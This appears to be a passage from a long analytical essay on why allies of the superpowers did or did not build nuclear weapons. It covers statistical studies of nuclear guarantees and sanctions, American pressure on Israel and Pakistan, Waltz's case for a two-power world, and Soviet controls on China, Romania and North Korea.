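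Public opposition made a national bomb harder for any government to propose. Marina Henke's *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, in Engelsberg Ideas, describes the mass campaign against nuclear arms in the late 1950s and the Göttingen Manifesto of 1957, in which leading nuclear physicists publicly rejected nuclear weapons for West Germany. Soviet leaders warned that a West German bomb would destabilise Europe, and they used Adenauer's statements about nuclear weapons to justify their pressure over Berlin. Neither the public opposition nor the Soviet pressure prevented the project with France and Italy, which also began in 1957, but they may have helped to ensure that no government tried again.

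Concern about status, by contrast, helps to explain why West Germany resisted the NPT for so long, as its leaders resented the prospect of ranking below Britain and France. Cost does not seem to have decided the matter. The government complained throughout the 1960s that it could not afford more defence spending, but when its officials objected to the NPT on economic grounds, they argued that signing might damage the civilian nuclear industry.

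### What the statistical studies find

Because single cases are open to interpretation, several scholars have looked for a pattern across many countries. The American alliance system compares poorly in raw counts. By the 1970s, according to Lanoszka, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons, as had one of seven Warsaw Pact members. But these counts do not measure how many would have considered them without a guarantee.

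Statistical studies try to estimate that difference by comparing states with and without a nuclear-armed protector. Researchers typically classify each state in each year as doing nothing, exploring a weapon, pursuing one or acquiring one, and control for other influences such as wealth and rivalry. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Neil Narang, 2014) reviews these studies and shows that their results conflict. (Neil Narang is not the Vipin Narang who classified strategies of proliferation.) Sonali Singh and Christopher Way in 2004, and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke in 2007, found that a pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to acquire the bomb but had no significant effect on whether it pursued one. Matthew Fuhrmann in 2009, and Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt in 2010, found that protected states were more likely to start a program or acquire a weapon.

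Two studies from 2014 are more favourable to guarantees. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, whose study was the first to make guarantees its main subject, found that they made states less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter found that stationing troops abroad strengthens alliance commitments and curbs proliferation, which agrees with Lanoszka's emphasis on soldiers. Neil Narang analysed defence pacts between 1950 and 2001 and found that allies are less likely to pursue a bomb, and spend less on defence, when their treaty states precisely when it applies and creates joint military institutions.

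These studies may contain thousands of yearly observations, but only about thirty states have ever considered a bomb, so classifying a few of them differently can change the result. Major studies disagree about whether West Germany pursued nuclear weapons, and Bollfrass judges that Bleek and Lorber's coding is closest to the historical record. In his introduction, Neil Narang cites South Korea and Taiwan as states whose alliances kept them from pursuing nuclear weapons, although declassified American documents show that both had weapons programs.

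Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these studies. Bloc leaders tend to give guarantees to allies in danger, and these are the states most likely to want a bomb. This alone could make guarantees appear to encourage proliferation. A state that has decided against the bomb may also seek a guarantee for that reason, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

### Pressure that leaves no visible case

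Sanctions raise a similar difficulty, since the most effective threats leave no program to study or punishment to record. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, showed that governments' reasons for imposing sanctions are linked to whether the sanctions succeed, so studies that look only at imposed sanctions give a distorted picture. He dealt with this by estimating both the imposition and the success of sanctions in one model.

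This distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thirty allies would start a program if nobody threatened them. Twenty-four depend heavily on the leader and never begin because they expect punishment to hurt them. The other six go ahead, the leader punishes all six, and one gives up. A researcher who counts only the punished programs finds one success in six, or 17 percent, although the policy has prevented or ended 25 programs out of 30, or 83 percent. But if the 24 dependent allies never wanted a bomb, the policy has stopped only one program, and the researcher would see exactly the same record of sanctions.

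Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the American threat of sanctions became credible only in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and Washington began to use them regularly. If sanctions deter, states that depend on the United States should no longer start nuclear weapons programs after that date, while other states may still do so. Miller finds this pattern in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and supports it with a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued the bomb, and sanctions have failed to stop programs already under way.

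The inference is plausible, but other things changed at about the same time. The NPT had come into force in 1970, and exporters were tightening their rules on nuclear sales. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressed Seoul and Taipei quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have learned much from those cases. The public laws are better evidence of a signal than the secret diplomacy. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Fuhrmann takes the argument to imply that the world would otherwise have far more than nine nuclear powers. That estimate depends on how many of the states that held back wanted a bomb.

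Miller and Lanoszka both conclude that preventing a nuclear program is much easier than ending one, but they disagree about what prevents it. Miller emphasises the fear of losing American trade and support, while Lanoszka emphasises the presence of American troops. An ally that depends on the United States usually has both that fear and American troops on its soil, so the two causes are hard to separate.

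Miller also uses his theory to explain why Bonn did not foresee American pressure and hold back from the beginning, a question he thinks Gerzhoy leaves open. In the 1950s the United States had no reputation for punishing allies that sought the bomb, and it had recently watched Britain build one. Such a reputation can also weaken if allies see Washington leave other states' programs unpunished, as it did with Israel and, for long periods, Pakistan.

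## When the bloc leader does not carry out its threats: Israel and Pakistan

The United States gave Israel and Pakistan substantial support that it could threaten to withhold. It sold Israel its best combat aircraft, and in the 1980s it gave Pakistan more than $500 million a year. American presidents warned both governments not to build nuclear weapons, but both did. The United States cut off Pakistan's aid in 1990, when Pakistan already had the parts of a bomb. Israel, which still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, lost no American support.

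### Kennedy's near-ultimatum

Israel built its nuclear complex at Dimona with French help under a secret agreement of 1957. American officials discovered it late in 1960, shortly before John F. Kennedy became president. Kennedy's leverage was American political support and, increasingly, arms. He had no fuel contract or reactor loan to cancel. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out that the United States had played no part in building Dimona and that Israel had broken no international law or agreement.

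In April 1963 Kennedy asked Israel to give American scientists full access to the Dimona reactor twice a year. His analysts estimated that it could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The State Department wanted visits that often because Israel could otherwise unload the fuel every six months, the schedule that would yield the most weapons-grade plutonium.

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion answered by writing about Israel's security instead. He warned of another Holocaust and asked for a joint American and Soviet guarantee, then for a bilateral security agreement with Washington. Kennedy refused because open favouritism towards Israel would damage American relations with the Arab states. Robert Komer, his adviser on the Middle East, argued that Israel would go ahead with the bomb unless it received security guarantees. The State Department drafted an offer of such assurances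 in exchange for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles. CIA analysts doubted Ben-Gurion would accept, since he had said no guarantee or alliance was enough without independent strength.

Kennedy's letters, which the National Security Archive published in full in 2019, grew blunter. In May he warned that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized" in public opinion if the US government could not get reliable information about Dimona. He presented the punishment as something other Americans would impose, as diplomats later did in Seoul when they invoked Congress. Ben-Gurion resigned in June, before the next letter reached him, and the American ambassador delivered a nearly identical letter to his successor, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July.

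Eshkol's circle believed Kennedy's threat. Yuval Ne'eman, a former science adviser, told Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, that those who knew of the letters saw a real crisis (Cohen and Burr 2019, *Kennedy, Ben-Gurion and Dimona*). Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but avoided committing to two a year. On 27 May, Ben-Gurion had already offered annual visits, according to a State Department memorandum reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. The near-ultimatum therefore gained Kennedy little on the frequency of visits.

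### What the visitors to Dimona saw

The Israelis stage-managed the first two American tours of Dimona, the second of which, in 1962, lasted 45 minutes. American scientists then visited every year from 1964 to 1969. No visitor ever saw the most important building, a six-storey underground reprocessing plant. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how the staff spent weeks before each visit disguising the site as a research centre that would train Israelis for a future in nuclear power. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol told colleagues he feared the Americans would find the plant and expose him as a liar.

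Washington knew from the start that the visits had weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Commission, the American civilian nuclear agency, did not want other countries to suspect its regular safeguards inspectors of spying, so it proposed sending other scientists. Its officials admitted that visitors without access to the operating records could not account for the plutonium, and so could not rule out military use. The Israelis reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months, so a team that came once a year could miss a whole cycle.

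Israel finished the underground plant by 1965 and began to produce weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. The 1965 team reported no near-term possibility of a weapons program. The 1966 team conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, roughly half of what the Fat Man bomb contained. In March 1967 the head of State Department intelligence, Thomas Hughes, reported claims from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had a separation plant at Dimona, or nearly had one, and could assemble weapons in six to eight weeks. He doubted the timetable and wanted the next team to check. That team visited in late April and reported categorically that no such plant existed or was under construction. On the eve of the June war, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices.

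Better evidence had been available. In December 1960 an American intelligence committee had listed a plutonium separation plant as part of the project, but later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build, and Cohen and Burr cannot explain why. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020) reports that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the American embassy in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had started a weapons project. President Lyndon Johnson's officials mostly believed otherwise. They were also trying to persuade Eshkol to let them reassure President Nasser of Egypt with the results of the visits, so a clean report was useful to them.

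### The Phantom jets

Arms sales gave the United States stronger leverage, which increased in June 1967 when France, until then Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft, stopped deliveries. Kennedy had agreed in 1962 to sell Israel Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, and Johnson added tanks and light bombers. In return, Israel repeated the formula that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region. Its deputy defence minister, Shimon Peres, had improvised those words when Kennedy questioned him unexpectedly in 1963.

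In late 1968 the United States and Israel were negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantoms, among the best fighter-bombers of their day. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon official in charge, tried to make the sale conditional on Israel's signing the NPT. He also asked what Israel meant by its pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said it meant testing a weapon or announcing one, while Warnke thought that possessing all the physical parts was enough. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing Israel, and in the letters that completed the sale, each government kept its own definition.

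Warnke was by then convinced that Israel was, for practical purposes, a nuclear power. The aircraft had not yet been delivered, and in February 1969 he urged Melvin Laird, the defence secretary in the new Nixon administration, to make a sustained effort to stop the program. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen 2014) shows that senior officials agreed on the aim but disagreed about the method. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to make heavier demands from the start. Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote in July that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands.

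Kissinger, now national security adviser, told Nixon in a memorandum of 19 July that the Israelis would not take Washington seriously unless it was "prepared to withhold something they very much need", according to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*. But Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage. When Packard and Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson met Rabin on 29 July, they read him a tough statement and asked about the NPT, Israel's missiles and the meaning of "introduce". Rabin gave no answers and proposed leaving the matter for Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit in September. The first Phantoms reached Israel that month, before Meir met Nixon.

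### The understanding of 1969

Nixon and Meir talked alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives seem to hold a record of the conversation, and American officials who asked for one at the time did not get it. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a weapon, and that the White House in return stopped pressing her. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) describes what followed. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of that conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, some of whom were still trying to schedule one in June. The last team to visit, in July 1969, had complained that the US government would not support a real inspection.

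Nixon left no explanation, but Kissinger's July draft suggests one. Kissinger wrote that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". American analysts had warned in 1963 that the Arab states would turn to Moscow if Israel acquired the weapon. Keeping the bomb secret avoided some of that damage. Punishing Israel would have required a public quarrel over aircraft that Israel wanted to use against countries the Soviet Union was arming.

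By 1969 it was also too late to use the Phantoms to get what Kennedy had wanted, a program that stopped short of a weapon, because Israel had assembled its first devices two years earlier. The United States might still have used the jets to get Israel to sign the NPT or promise not to keep finished weapons. Kissinger thought Israel could be persuaded to sign because the treaty's loopholes would let it continue its research.

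### Two routes to a Pakistani bomb

Pakistan had a formal alliance with the United States from the 1950s, but the alliance was directed against communism, and Pakistan's main enemy was India. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned Pakistan's eastern half into Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, gathered scientists in January 1972 and told them to work towards a bomb. India's nuclear test in May 1974 removed any doubt about the project. Debs and Monteiro argue that an ally is most likely to build a weapon when its protector covers only some of the threats it faces, and Pakistan fits that description closely.

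Pakistan's first route to a bomb was plutonium. In March 1976 France and Pakistan signed an agreement for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, designed to handle about 100 tons of fuel a year. Pakistan's only power reactor was a small Canadian one, which needed far less capacity. That August Kissinger, by then secretary of state, went to Pakistan and offered about a hundred A-7 attack aircraft if Bhutto gave up the plant. Bhutto refused, and the Carter administration withdrew the offer the following year.

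American pressure worked better on France than on Pakistan. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, had not agreed to cancel anything. The plant stopped because France backed out in 1978, after its contractor had handed over most of the plans. Taiwan's purchase from West Germany had also ended in 1973 because the supplier withdrew.

By then Pakistan had a second route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European uranium enrichment company Urenco, and came home in December 1975 with copied centrifuge designs. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Thousands of centrifuges in sequence can enrich it to weapons grade. An enrichment plant needs neither a reactor nor used fuel,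 which is where inspectors in Taiwan had looked. Khan's agents bought components separately from Western companies, so there was no single contract that Washington could persuade another government to cancel, and many of the parts looked like ordinary industrial goods.

### The laws and the exceptions

Meanwhile, Congress passed a series of laws between 1976 and 1985 to give presidents less freedom to overlook such programs. Several were written with Pakistan in mind.

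| Law | What it does | What happened to Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment, 1976 | Ends economic and military aid to a country that trades in enrichment technology without full safeguards (at first it covered reprocessing too) | Carter cut off aid in April 1979 |
| Glenn Amendment, 1977 | Ends aid over trade in reprocessing technology, or if a state without recognised nuclear weapons explodes a device | Carter suspended aid in September 1977 and resumed it after France withdrew |
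| Pakistan waiver, 1981 | Lets the president set the Symington Amendment aside for six years | Congress renewed it in December 1987 |
| Pressler Amendment, 1985 | Requires the president to certify every year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid reduces the risk of its getting one | Certified until 1989, then cut off in October 1990 |
| Solarz Amendment, 1985 | Ends aid to a country that illegally obtains American goods for a bomb | Reagan waived it in January 1988 |

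The April 1979 aid cut-off was the last time that decade that Washington acted on its evidence. It exempted food aid, and the rest of the aid was small, so Zia had little to lose. On 27 December Soviet troops overthrew the government of Afghanistan, Pakistan's neighbour. The day before, as the troops were arriving, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had written to the president that nonproliferation could no longer dictate policy towards Pakistan.

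Carter offered Zia $400 million over two years in January 1980. Zia dismissed it as "peanuts" and waited for the next president. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on $3.2 billion over six years, more than two and a half times as much per year, and let Pakistan buy 40 F-16 fighters. That December, Congress passed the waiver that made the aid legal.

The weapons that the CIA bought for the Afghan resistance went through Pakistani territory, and Zia's intelligence service distributed them. Revolutionary Iran, which also had a long border with Afghanistan, was hostile to the United States. Washington therefore depended on Pakistan for help that no other ally could provide, although Snyder had described superpowers as far less dependent on their allies than the allies were on them.

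### Red lines that moved

Between 1982 and 1985, Reagan and his envoys negotiated limits on the program with Zia instead of demanding that he end it. *Defending Frenemies* (Taliaferro 2019) calls these limits nuclear "red lines". Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, went to Pakistan in 1982 to confront Zia with American evidence, and Zia denied everything. That November, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his assurances. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. American intelligence later concluded that Pakistan had exceeded that level, but the aid continued.

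The Pressler Amendment came out of the same bargaining. Some senators wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a weapon. The administration could not have done so honestly, and Congress settled on wording that covered possession alone. This let Pakistan finish the parts as long as it did not assemble them.

In July 1987 American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who had tried to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges from a company in Pennsylvania. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that if Washington did nothing, Zia would conclude that he could lie to it without punishment. Reagan waived the penalty, and Congress supported a new package of $4.02 billion over six years.

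The last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan again that October, but declined to in October 1990. The decision stopped more than $560 million in aid for the coming year. It also left 28 F-16s, for which Pakistan had paid about $650 million, in American hands. The two governments did not settle that dispute until 1998. Pakistan told Washington in the early 1990s that it had stopped making highly enriched uranium, but it would not destroy its existing bomb parts. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, 17 days after India did.

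### When *c* falls

In the stopping rule, the ally multiplies the threatened loss *L* by the chance of detection (*d*) and the chance that the leader then acts (*c*). Defenders of the aid to Pakistan argued that it gave Washington influence and made Pakistan feel safer. The aid did raise *L*, but the war that justified it also made it hard to withdraw, which lowered *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program was worth 10 to Pakistan and that Washington was 90 percent likely to detect it. Before the invasion, Pakistan stood to lose aid and goodwill worth 10 and saw a 50 percent chance of being punished if caught, so its expected loss was 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. After 1981 it stood to lose 40, but with a war on, it saw only a 5 percent chance of punishment. Its expected loss fell to 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8, so the threat deterred it less even though it had four times as much to lose.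 With that much at stake, a 28 percent chance of punishment would have been enough to stop the program.

The aid also does not count as *G*, the leader's offer for stopping, because Pakistan received it whether it stopped or not. It could still have lowered *V*, the value of the program, by making Pakistan feel safer, and the F-16s may have done so a little. But the United States was not offering to defend Pakistan against India, the reason Pakistan wanted the bomb.

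American pressure on Israel failed for different reasons in 1963 and 1969. In 1963 Israeli leaders took Kennedy's threat seriously, but his scientists had almost no chance of finding the underground plant. In 1969 American officials had little doubt about what Israel had built, but Nixon would not threaten Israel. If the chance of detection, *d*, was 0.1 in 1963 and 0.9 in 1969, and the credibility of a threat, *c*, was 0.5 and then 0.05, their product was about 0.05 both times. Israel could therefore discount any American threat by about 95 percent in either year.

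Both allies did hold back from open testing for years. Israel has never declared a weapon or openly tested one, and Pakistan waited until India had tested in 1998, although it had been able to build a bomb for a decade. An open test would have embarrassed any president, and for Pakistan the Glenn Amendment made the penalty nearly automatic. A threat that the ally believed may therefore have deterred testing. The evidence is weaker for Pakistan, which had its own reasons to avoid provoking India and could deter India without a test.

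### What separated these cases from the successes

Washington could interfere with the supply of nuclear technology to all four countries, but it discovered Israel's project after France had agreed to build it, and Pakistan's key purchases were too small and scattered to block. China also helped Pakistan and is widely reported to have given it a tested bomb design. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, relied heavily on American reactors and fuel for their civilian power industries.

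The second difference is what the leader wanted from the ally. The historian Francis Gavin treats containing rival powers and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as pillars of a single American strategy. Taliaferro replies that containment sometimes undercut nonproliferation. He argues that administrations coerced an ally when the regional balance of power favoured the United States and threats there seemed distant, and offered inducements or gave way when the balance looked unfavourable and the threat close. If Congress made either course harder, the result was a mixture of the two.

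Pakistan's case strongly supports Taliaferro's argument, because its program continued throughout while American policy changed when the Soviet army entered and left Afghanistan. Israel's case fits less well. Moscow armed Arab states during both the Kennedy and Nixon presidencies, and American policy may have softened simply because Israel had finished its weapon. Taliaferro's conditions also depend on how policymakers perceived the danger, which is easier to establish afterwards than to predict.

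Congress had made the threat to South Korea's reactor loan more believable, but domestic politics made threats against Israel less so. In the spring of 1963, with an election due the next year, Kennedy was looking for ways to satisfy demands for a more pro-Israeli policy. He gave his deputy counsel, Myer Feldman, the power to approve State Department telegrams on Israel that had domestic implications. In Pakistan's case, Congress wrote the world's toughest sanctions and then added exceptions to them. The Pressler Amendment did finally constrain a president in 1990, but by then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and he had little reason to resist.

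Timing may matter most. Dalton (2026), who considers American efforts against proliferation remarkably effective overall, treats Israel, India and Pakistan as exceptions because their ambitions mostly predated the international rules. That explanation fits Israel, which had assembled devices before the NPT existed, but only partly fits Pakistan, which decided to seek a bomb in 1972, two years after the treaty came into force but before the American sanctions laws and the common export rules. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant before a French company had built it, and Taiwan closed its plant before separating any plutonium there. Pakistan in 1990, with India as its neighbour, would have had to destroy bomb parts it already had to recover aid it had just learned to manage without.

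### Whether Washington spares democracies

Robert Kelly (2025) offers a different explanation in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*. He argues that liberal states see themselves as a community whose members should persuade rather than threaten one another. If the United States coerced a fellow democracy to keep it from building a bomb, it would weaken its claim to lead that community, and other members might keep their distance. If it gave way, it would sacrifice its interest in nonproliferation. Kelly notes that the United States accommodated Britain, France, Israel and India, and that within a few years it dropped the sanctions it had imposed on India over the 1998 tests.

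Israel fits the outcome Kelly describes, since Washington has never punished it. But American pressure was not gentle in 1963, when Kennedy wrote to two Israeli prime ministers in terms that their advisers read as an ultimatum. Israel was as democratic under Meir as under Eshkol, so its form of government cannot explain why Nixon stopped pressing. Kelly also acknowledges American moves against West Germany, another democracy.

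Pakistan is harder for the theory to explain. Kelly calls it "partially democratic", but Zia ruled as a military dictator for most of the years he received American aid, and his government had hanged Bhutto two days before the 1979 cut-off. Elections returned civilians to power in late 1988, and the certification lapsed less than two years later. The United States had aided the dictator and cut off his elected successors, roughly the reverse of what a rule of sparing liberal states would predict. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships too, and Washington pressed both hard.

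Shared democracy may still matter indirectly, through voters and legislators who sympathise with an ally and punish a president politically for threatening it. Israel had such supporters in the United States, and Pakistan had very few. Pakistan's protection depended on the war in neighbouring Afghanistan and ended soon after it.

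## Whether restraint depends on a world of two blocs

Pakistan kept its American aid through the 1980s despite its nuclear program, because Washington was helping to fight the Soviet army in neighboring Afghanistan. Some theorists expect superpower rivalry to strengthen restraint instead. They argue that the contest between two superpowers gave each firm control over its allies, and that a world of several great powers would lack this discipline.

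### Waltz's case for two powers

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), which argued that peace was safer with two great powers than with several. Many scholars of his day thought several were safer, because they could change partners to check any that grew too strong. Waltz reasoned that each superpower had only the other to fear, so it noticed the other's small gains early and could not leave the response to another state. Each also supplied most of its bloc's strength, so it could withstand losing an ally.

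He developed the point about allies in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by comparing two crises. In 1914 Germany depended so heavily on Austria-Hungary that it could not let its ally be defeated or change sides, so it followed Austria into war over Serbia. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt without telling the United States, and President Eisenhower refused to support the British pound until they withdrew. Eisenhower could punish two of his most important allies because even losing them would not have put the Soviet Union ahead.

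Waltz (2000) later restated the other half of the argument, that as the number of great powers grows, each finds it harder to judge how strong the others are and whether their coalitions will hold.

For nuclear programs, the theory implies a high *c*, the chance that the leader carries out its threat, because a leader that can do without an ally loses little by punishing it. But the theory does not explain why the leader would want to punish it. If losing an ally matters little, the ally's bomb may not matter much either. Waltz himself was relaxed about allies getting the bomb. He did not think nuclear weapons turned middle-sized states into great powers, and he later wrote of their spread that "more may be better".

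He also saw that inequality of strength gives weak allies some freedom to behave irresponsibly, because the leader defends them for its own reasons. In the notation used for West Germany, *b*, the chance that the leader leaves if the ally continues its program, is then low, so the ally expects to lose little by continuing. The same inequality can make an ally both easy to punish and unlikely to be abandoned.

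### Why rivalry can protect an ally

A leader competing with another great power wants its allies' bases, territory and loyalty, and it may overlook a weapons program to keep them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes him in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017).

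Another contributor, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, describes an earlier example from the 1950s, when Washington tried to stop Western Europe's atomic energy body from building its own plant to separate nuclear material. After the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, the Eisenhower administration decided it had to share some nuclear weapons with its allies. Sharing was partly meant to keep the allies from building their own, but it also made them more interested in nuclear weapons. In 1960, members of a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

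Competition also affects who sells nuclear technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), by the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, divides the participants into buyers, suppliers and what she calls "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what suppliers sell. A buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against one another to get a lower price, better equipment and looser inspections. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows the buyer could turn to others. Gheorghe points out that a buyer with access to ten suppliers can choose four to bid against one another in 210 ways.

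India did this with both superpowers. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether they had made a deal with the Soviets, and later described the generous terms on offer. American companies built India's first nuclear power stations, and one helped design its reprocessing plant. India separated its first plutonium in 1964 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian reactor.

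Washington and Moscow were both trying to prevent an Indian bomb. Each feared that the other would impose weaker controls, so each tried to win the sale. Neither was India's bloc leader, so the case is better evidence about competition between the blocs than about discipline within them.

### Twelve states that considered a bomb

If having two blocs produces discipline, restraint should have worked throughout the Cold War, but if rivalry weakens discipline, restraint should have worked better when relations between the superpowers were better. The table below lists twelve states that sought or considered a bomb, roughly in the order they became a concern.

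| State | Tie to a bloc | Pressure or control by a superpower | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | American treaty ally from 1949 | United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946 and resumed it in 1958 | Tested in 1952 |
| France | American treaty ally | United States withheld help and discouraged a separate French force | Tested in 1960 |
| China | Soviet treaty ally from 1950 | Soviet Union gave extensive help, then withdrew it in 1959 and 1960 | Tested in 1964 |
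| West Germany | American treaty ally | United States offered a share in nuclear planning and pressed it to join the NPT | No bomb; signed in 1969 |
| Israel | Informal American partner | United States demanded visits to Dimona, then stopped pressing in 1969 | Assembled devices in 1967 |
| India | Non-aligned | Both superpowers competed to supply reactors | Tested in 1974 |
| South Korea | American treaty ally | United States threatened reactor credits, then the wider alliance | Gave up the program around 1981 |
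| Taiwan | American treaty ally until 1980 | United States inspected repeatedly and threatened nuclear supplies | Closed its secret plant in 1988 |
| Pakistan | American ally against communism | United States cut off aid in 1979, restored it, and cut it off again in 1990 | Had bomb parts by 1990; tested in 1998 |
| South Africa | Anti-communist, without an American treaty | United States withheld reactor fuel; both superpowers opposed a test in 1977 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
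| Romania | Soviet treaty ally | Soviet Union offered a reactor if it could take back the used fuel | Separated a little plutonium; stopped after 1989 |
| North Korea | Soviet and Chinese treaty ally | Soviet Union made NPT membership a condition of supplying reactors | Joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003, tested in 2006 |

Seven of the twelve armed themselves during the Cold War. With the two superpowers, that makes nine of the ten states that have ever had nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only one to have acquired them since, and South Africa is the only one to have built its own and given them up.

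The table overstates how often restraint failed, because it omits allies that never started a program. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that having two blocs was enough to restrain allies. France and China were treaty allies when they began their weapons programs, and Britain became one before its first test, yet all three built a bomb. They were also among the strongest allies either superpower had. South Korea, Taiwan and Romania, which never built a bomb, were weaker and relied more on foreign suppliers. The gap in strength between a leader and a particular ally seems to have mattered more than the number of great powers.

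The timing of proliferation supports the argument about rivalry. By Gheorghe's count, seven states, including the superpowers, had acquired nuclear weapons by 1974, and only two more did between 1975 and 1990, though the world was bipolar in both periods. She attributes the difference mainly to better relations between Washington and Moscow, which let them control the nuclear market together.

Her division of the Cold War is open to dispute. She treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, though it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the nuclear tension of the early 1980s. The states best able to build a bomb also tended to build one first, so proliferation would have slowed somewhat anyway. The two states that armed themselves after 1974, South Africa and Pakistan, had found ways to enrich uranium without buying a complete plant from abroad.

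### How the Soviet Union restrained its allies

China was Moscow's hardest case. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. It had already begun helping China build its nuclear industry, including the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote that they would not supply the bomb because this could harm their test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. They withdrew their technical advisers the following year. China continued alone and tested a uranium bomb in October 1964.

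Withdrawing Soviet aid probably delayed China's bomb, but it did not change Mao Zedong's mind about building one. The Soviet Union had more direct nuclear leverage over China than the United States ever had over Israel, because it was China's formal ally, trained its engineers and supplied its equipment. But Moscow could not take back the training and equipment it had already provided. By 1960 the two governments were quarrelling openly about ideology, the 1958 Taiwan crisis and relations with the West, so Moscow had little goodwill left that it could threaten to withdraw.

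After that, Moscow kept tighter control in Eastern Europe. It usually supplied power reactors with Soviet fuel and took the used fuel back. An ally that sends its used fuel away has no plutonium to separate, so the bloc leader does not need to agree with the ally about its intentions. This method relies mainly on denial, and it works as long as the ally cannot buy a reactor elsewhere.

Romania did have other suppliers to turn to. In March 1967 its prime minister, Ion Maurer, told Soviet leaders that his country did not plan to build nuclear weapons because it could not, and that it probably would if it could. That December Moscow offered a power reactor that would run on Soviet enriched uranium, with the used fuel to be returned. Romania turned to the West and, according to Gheorghe, negotiated with companies from at least seven countries. Canada's terms were so generous that the head of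 its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1976 Canada agreed to supply five reactors of a type that makes more plutonium than the Soviet design.

Western governments helped Romania, a Soviet ally, to escape Soviet controls, partly to make money and partly because they liked its independence from Moscow. The United States sold Romania a research reactor in 1974. In 1978 France sold it hot cells, shielded chambers for handling used fuel, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American company had offered. Romanian scientists used the hot cells to separate a small amount of plutonium in 1985.

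Narang cites evidence that a Soviet commitment to protect Syria also helped dissuade it from building a bomb in response to Israel's. The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's first research reactor in the 1960s. In 1985 Moscow agreed to build North Korea a nuclear power station if it joined the NPT, which it did that December.

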